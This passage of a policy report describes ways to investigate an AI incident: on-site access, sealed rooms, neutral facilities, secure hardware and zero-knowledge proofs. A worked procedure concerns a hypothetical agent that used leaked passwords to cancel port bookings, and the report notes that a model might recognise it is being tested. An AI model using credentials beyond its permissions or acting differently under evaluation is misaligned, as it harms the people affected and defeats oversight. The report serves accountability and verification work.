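Investigators can visit the developer's offices to read transcripts, question staff and have tests run without any weights leaving the building. METR worked at OpenAI's offices on terms that the company largely set. Visitors have to trust the staff about which model the machines are running. This method is available now, and it suits the largest models because the developer already has the computers to run them.

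*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues for giving outside assessors access to developers' live internal systems, which most third-party evaluations have lacked. Assessors who can query those systems directly depend less on what the developer's staff choose to show them, although the developer still administers the systems.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, deals with a similar conflict. A chemical plant has legitimate trade secrets but might also be making weapons. A member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection at short notice. Under rules called managed access, the inspected state may cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and restrict the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present. It may also limit inspectors to buildings they choose at random. If it gives less than full access, it must make every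 reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion in another way.

An AI inquiry could use most of these rules. Investigators could choose training runs at random and use a search program that displays only how many contained stolen passwords. The developer would have to offer other evidence about any run it refused to open.

The inspected state can take up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site, but the convention also lets them monitor vehicles leaving it during that time. Fingerprints of an AI model's files would serve the same purpose. They would reveal whether a developer had altered a file while lawyers argued about access, though they would not prevent it from doing so.

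International inspectors have carried out thousands of routine visits to chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. States have practised challenge inspections but apparently never requested a real one. Rival states have agreed on detailed rules for protecting secrets, but nobody knows how well those rules would work if one state openly accused another of cheating.

### A sealed code room

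In 2010, after reports of Toyota cars accelerating out of control, the American road safety regulator asked NASA to examine the electronic throttle. NASA's engineers studied more than 280,000 lines of software. In February 2011 the regulator announced that they had found no electronic flaw capable of causing the dangerous high-speed incidents. NASA was more cautious, saying that it had found no proof that the electronics were responsible but that this did not rule them out.

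Experts for people suing Toyota later examined the code for much longer, about 18 months, in a guarded room with no internet connection. One of them, Michael Barr, told an Oklahoma court in 2013 that the software was defective and that the failure of a single program task could leave the throttle open. He also testified that NASA had been wrongly told that the 2005 Camry's main memory could detect and correct errors. The jury found Toyota liable for a crash that killed one woman and injured another, and awarded $3 million. Toyota settled before the jury decided on punitive damages.

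NASA looked for proof that the electronics had caused the reported incidents, while the court had to decide whether a defect was more likely than not to have caused one crash. The failure Barr described would have left no trace in the car, and he did not prove that it had happened there. His testimony therefore does not refute NASA's cautious conclusion, but it does undermine the firmer version that the government gave the public.

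A sealed room can therefore protect a company's secrets while outsiders examine the evidence in depth, but it can't guarantee that what the company tells them about the evidence is true. The memory could have been checked on the car itself. Investigators of an AI incident should likewise check every statement about the model that matters to their conclusion, such as which version ran and with what settings.

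Reading would also reveal less than it did with Toyota's software. Investigators can read a model's training code, the rules used to reward it and its standing instructions, but to learn anything from the weights they need computers that can run the model. The room would therefore have to contain or connect to a small data centre cut off from the outside world.

### A neutral facility

A developer could also send a copy of the model to a guarded facility that neither it nor the harmed state controls. Investigators would no longer have to trust the developer's machines, but the developer would have to trust the facility's guards, administrators and host government.

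The best-known similar attempt was only partly neutral. In 2010 the Chinese company Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, England, where security-cleared staff examined the code of its telecoms equipment. Huawei owned and paid for the centre, but from 2014 a board chaired by a senior British cybersecurity official oversaw its work.

Huawei paid for the centre, but the centre still found serious weaknesses in the company's engineering. The centre's hardest problem was showing that the code it read was the code running in British networks. Programmers write source code, and other software converts it into the form that machines run. The centre could not reliably repeat this conversion and get the same result. In 2019 the board reported that it still could not be confident that the source code the centre had examined matched the code in use.

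This problem is easier in one respect for an AI model, because the weights are not compiled from something a person wrote, so a matching fingerprint shows that two files are identical. But developers often convert the weights to less precise numbers to make the model cheaper to run, which changes the file and sometimes the model's behaviour. Investigators would therefore need fingerprints of the original model, the version in use and the software around it.

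Each additional copy also gives thieves another target. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers it most promising to keep a model's weights in a small number of monitored locations, secured even against insiders. It also predicts that low-tech methods will be critical if states need verification soon. Having technicians from both states inspect the model in a guarded room is about the simplest such method. Enough chips to rerun an incident there would probably be affordable, but repeating a substantial part of the training would require a developer's computing budget.

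### Secure hardware that runs only agreed tests

Some chips support confidential computing, which means they can run a program in an encrypted area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. When the program starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. An outsider who checks the signature learns which program ran without seeing the data.

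*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a way to run safety tests on secure hardware. The developer loads the model, and the auditor loads the test questions and the program that scores the answers. The hardware runs the tests and signs the results, which go into a public register. The auditor doesn't see the model, and the developer doesn't see the questions, so it can't train the model to pass them. The prototype worked on Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model.

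The method shows that an agreed program ran on particular files, but everyone still has to trust the chip's maker and how it protects its keys. That is a problem between rival states because an American company, Nvidia, makes most of the leading AI chips. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting of more than 100 specialists, reports that the method usually offers only limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. It also reports that current versions are generally impractical for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

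*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes confidential computing as potentially very suitable for checking agreements between states. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, is more pessimistic about stopping determined opponents. He rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use, and found that fifteen already had commercial components in production. None was adequate against a highly capable state that ran the model itself. Secure hardware is therefore more convincing when the only concern is the developer's interest in the result than when its government might help it cheat.

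### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A developer can commit to its weights by publishing a fingerprint of them, and later prove mathematically that the committed model produced a particular output. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else about the weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that anyone can check such a proof without having to trust a chip maker. The drawback is that producing the proof takes a lot of computation.

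The developer first has to express the model's whole calculation as a very large set of equations. It commits to the weights and the intermediate values, and the checker then poses random challenges. A developer that had altered the calculation would almost certainly fail one of them. A valid proof shows that the equations hold for the committed numbers, but not that the investigators asked the right question or that the input was the one in the real incident.

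The time needed to prove a model's answer has fallen quickly. *DiFR* (2025) cited an estimate of about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters, or weights. (Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.) That estimate assumed a separate proof for each token, but newer systems can prove a whole answer at once. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports a proof covering 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds, at a cost of about 6.4 cents.

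| System, late 2026 | Largest model | Reported cost | Main limit for an incident inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | 32 billion parameters | 41 to 50 times as long as running the model | Repeated proofs would gradually reveal secret weights |
| FlashProve, from Anthropic | 400.7 billion parameters, of which 16.15 billion work on any one token | About 9 seconds per 1,024-token passage on one chip | By default, each proof checks only the token that follows the passage |
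| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion parameters, with partial tests on larger models | About 450 seconds of chip time per proof | By default, tolerates errors in just under half of the computation |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds to prove a 512-token test, after a much longer commitment step | Covers how a finished model performs, not how it was trained |

At Sable's price, proving a transcript of five million tokens would cost about $80, and many of METR's transcripts ran to several million. The real price would be much higher, because the model behind the attack was probably larger than 32 billion parameters and agents often work with far more text at once than the 16,384 tokens Sable has handled. Sable's proofs also don't hide the weights completely. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model's weights, so he recommends the system for open-weight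 models.

FlashProve does hide the weights and works on a much larger model. But like Sable, it proves the output of a simplified version that uses only whole numbers, because AI chips' usual arithmetic gives slightly different results on different machines. According to Solberg, FlashProve's version chose a different next token from the ordinary model at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 per cent in another. If such differences occurred independently at the lower rate, the two versions would agree throughout a 100-token passage less than once in a thousand attempts. An agent's actions can depend on thousands of earlier choices, so a proof about the simplified version does not show what the original did in a particular incident. Such proofs could still help investigators estimate how often the model misbehaves, if they first checked that both versions misbehave at similar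 rates.

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, tries to remove this difference by recording the ordinary model as it runs and proving randomly chosen parts of the calculation. The default settings are meant to catch a company that secretly serves customers a cheaper model. But an incident may depend on a single decision, such as an agent's use of a leaked password, and a developer could alter that passage without coming near the default limit of half the transcript. Song calculates that lowering the limit to a tenth would make a proof 6.6 times as expensive, and a developer could still alter a lot of text in a long transcript.

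A faster method also uses spot checks. The provider commits to all the intermediate values of a run and then reveals a random selection. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), committing to a run of a 7-billion-parameter model took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full proof with an older system took 388 seconds. The method gives a probability rather than a mathematical guarantee. The revealed values include some of the model's weights, so a developer would want to limit who sees them and how many checks those people make.

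Proofs are furthest from being useful for finding out which training episodes taught a model to break into other systems, the question that most needs white-box access. Xia and colleagues report that, in tests on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step of a light form of further training took two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, and on the same number of chips, proving three months of training would take 250 years. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids this delay by proving only that a finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chooses. Such a proof doesn't show which episodes taught the model the behavior, so for now people will have to read the training records.

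### A procedure for two states and a developer

Suppose Kenya and the United States want a joint finding about the agent that cancelled bookings at the Kenyan port, but the developer refuses to let the agent's weights leave its data centre. Investigators can combine the methods above as follows.

1. **Fix the evidence.** On the day it learns of the incident, the developer sends both states a separate fingerprint for the weights, the surrounding software, the standing instructions, the settings and each transcript. It adds a long random number to each file before computing the fingerprint. Otherwise, somebody could guess a short instruction and confirm the guess by computing the same fingerprint.

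2. **Link the model to the incident.** The port's logs contain the text that the agent sent to the booking system. In a sealed room at the data centre, technicians from both states give the committed model the recorded inputs and check whether it would probably have written the same text. DiFR offers a method for this kind of comparison, which allows for small numerical differences between machines. It needs the model, the full input and ideally the random numbers used in the original run, all of which should be available in the room.

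3. **Agree the tests.** Kenya and the United States each write a set of test situations and exchange fingerprints of them, but don't show them to the developer. They choose at random which ones to use. Each state secretly picks a number from 1 to 10,000, publishes its fingerprint and then reveals it. The sum, minus 10,000 if it is larger than that, selects a test from a numbered list. If either state picks its number at random, the other can't steer the choice.

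4. **Run the tests.** The technicians check the fingerprints again and disconnect the machines from outside networks. They run the model 1,000 times with the port full and 1,000 times with space available, keeping everything else the same. Only the agreed counts leave the room.

5. **Repeat a sample.** The technicians repeat 100 randomly chosen runs on machines that the two states have bought and brought into the room, and destroy the storage afterwards. If the developer's machines had faked 5 per cent of the results, this would almost certainly expose at least one, by the same arithmetic as for missing records.

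6. **Publish the finding.** The two states publish the fingerprints, the test situations, the counts and any objections from the developer or from each other. They might report that the committed model used a leaked password in 84 of 1,000 runs when the port was full and in 6 of 1,000 when it had space.

Such a result would be good evidence that the full port triggered the behaviour, although reruns have statistical limits and the model might recognise that it is being tested. The result would not show how the model had learned to use other people's passwords. To learn that, the states would need managed access to the training records.

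The second step is the most open to cheating. A commitment shows that a file has not changed since the developer made the fingerprint, but not that this file caused the incident. A dishonest developer could retrain the model slightly to use leaked passwords less often before sending the fingerprints, and hand over the altered version. Every later step would still run normally, but on the wrong model. The comparison with the port's logs would catch a crude substitute, but a lightly altered model might write ordinary booking messages exactly as the original did and behave differently only when it came across a password.

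This kind of cheating is much harder if an outside body already holds the model's fingerprint before an incident. A developer could deposit one for every version it deploys. At a gigabyte per second, computing a plain fingerprint of a two-terabyte model takes about half an hour. The more elaborate commitments that zero-knowledge proofs require take longer. zkLLMPoT took about two minutes per billion parameters on one chip, and at that rate a 400-billion-parameter model would take roughly 14 hours.

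Even with a deposit, investigators would not know which of several versions had answered the freight company. They could test every version, or the developer could sign each output in a way that ties it to the weights that produced it. Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype of such a system, according to FAR.AI.

Deposits would also have to cover models that a developer uses only internally. OpenAI encrypted one of its models after the Hugging Face attack. If an outside body held a fingerprint of that model from July, a later inquiry could confirm that the file OpenAI decrypted was the model its agents had been running on.
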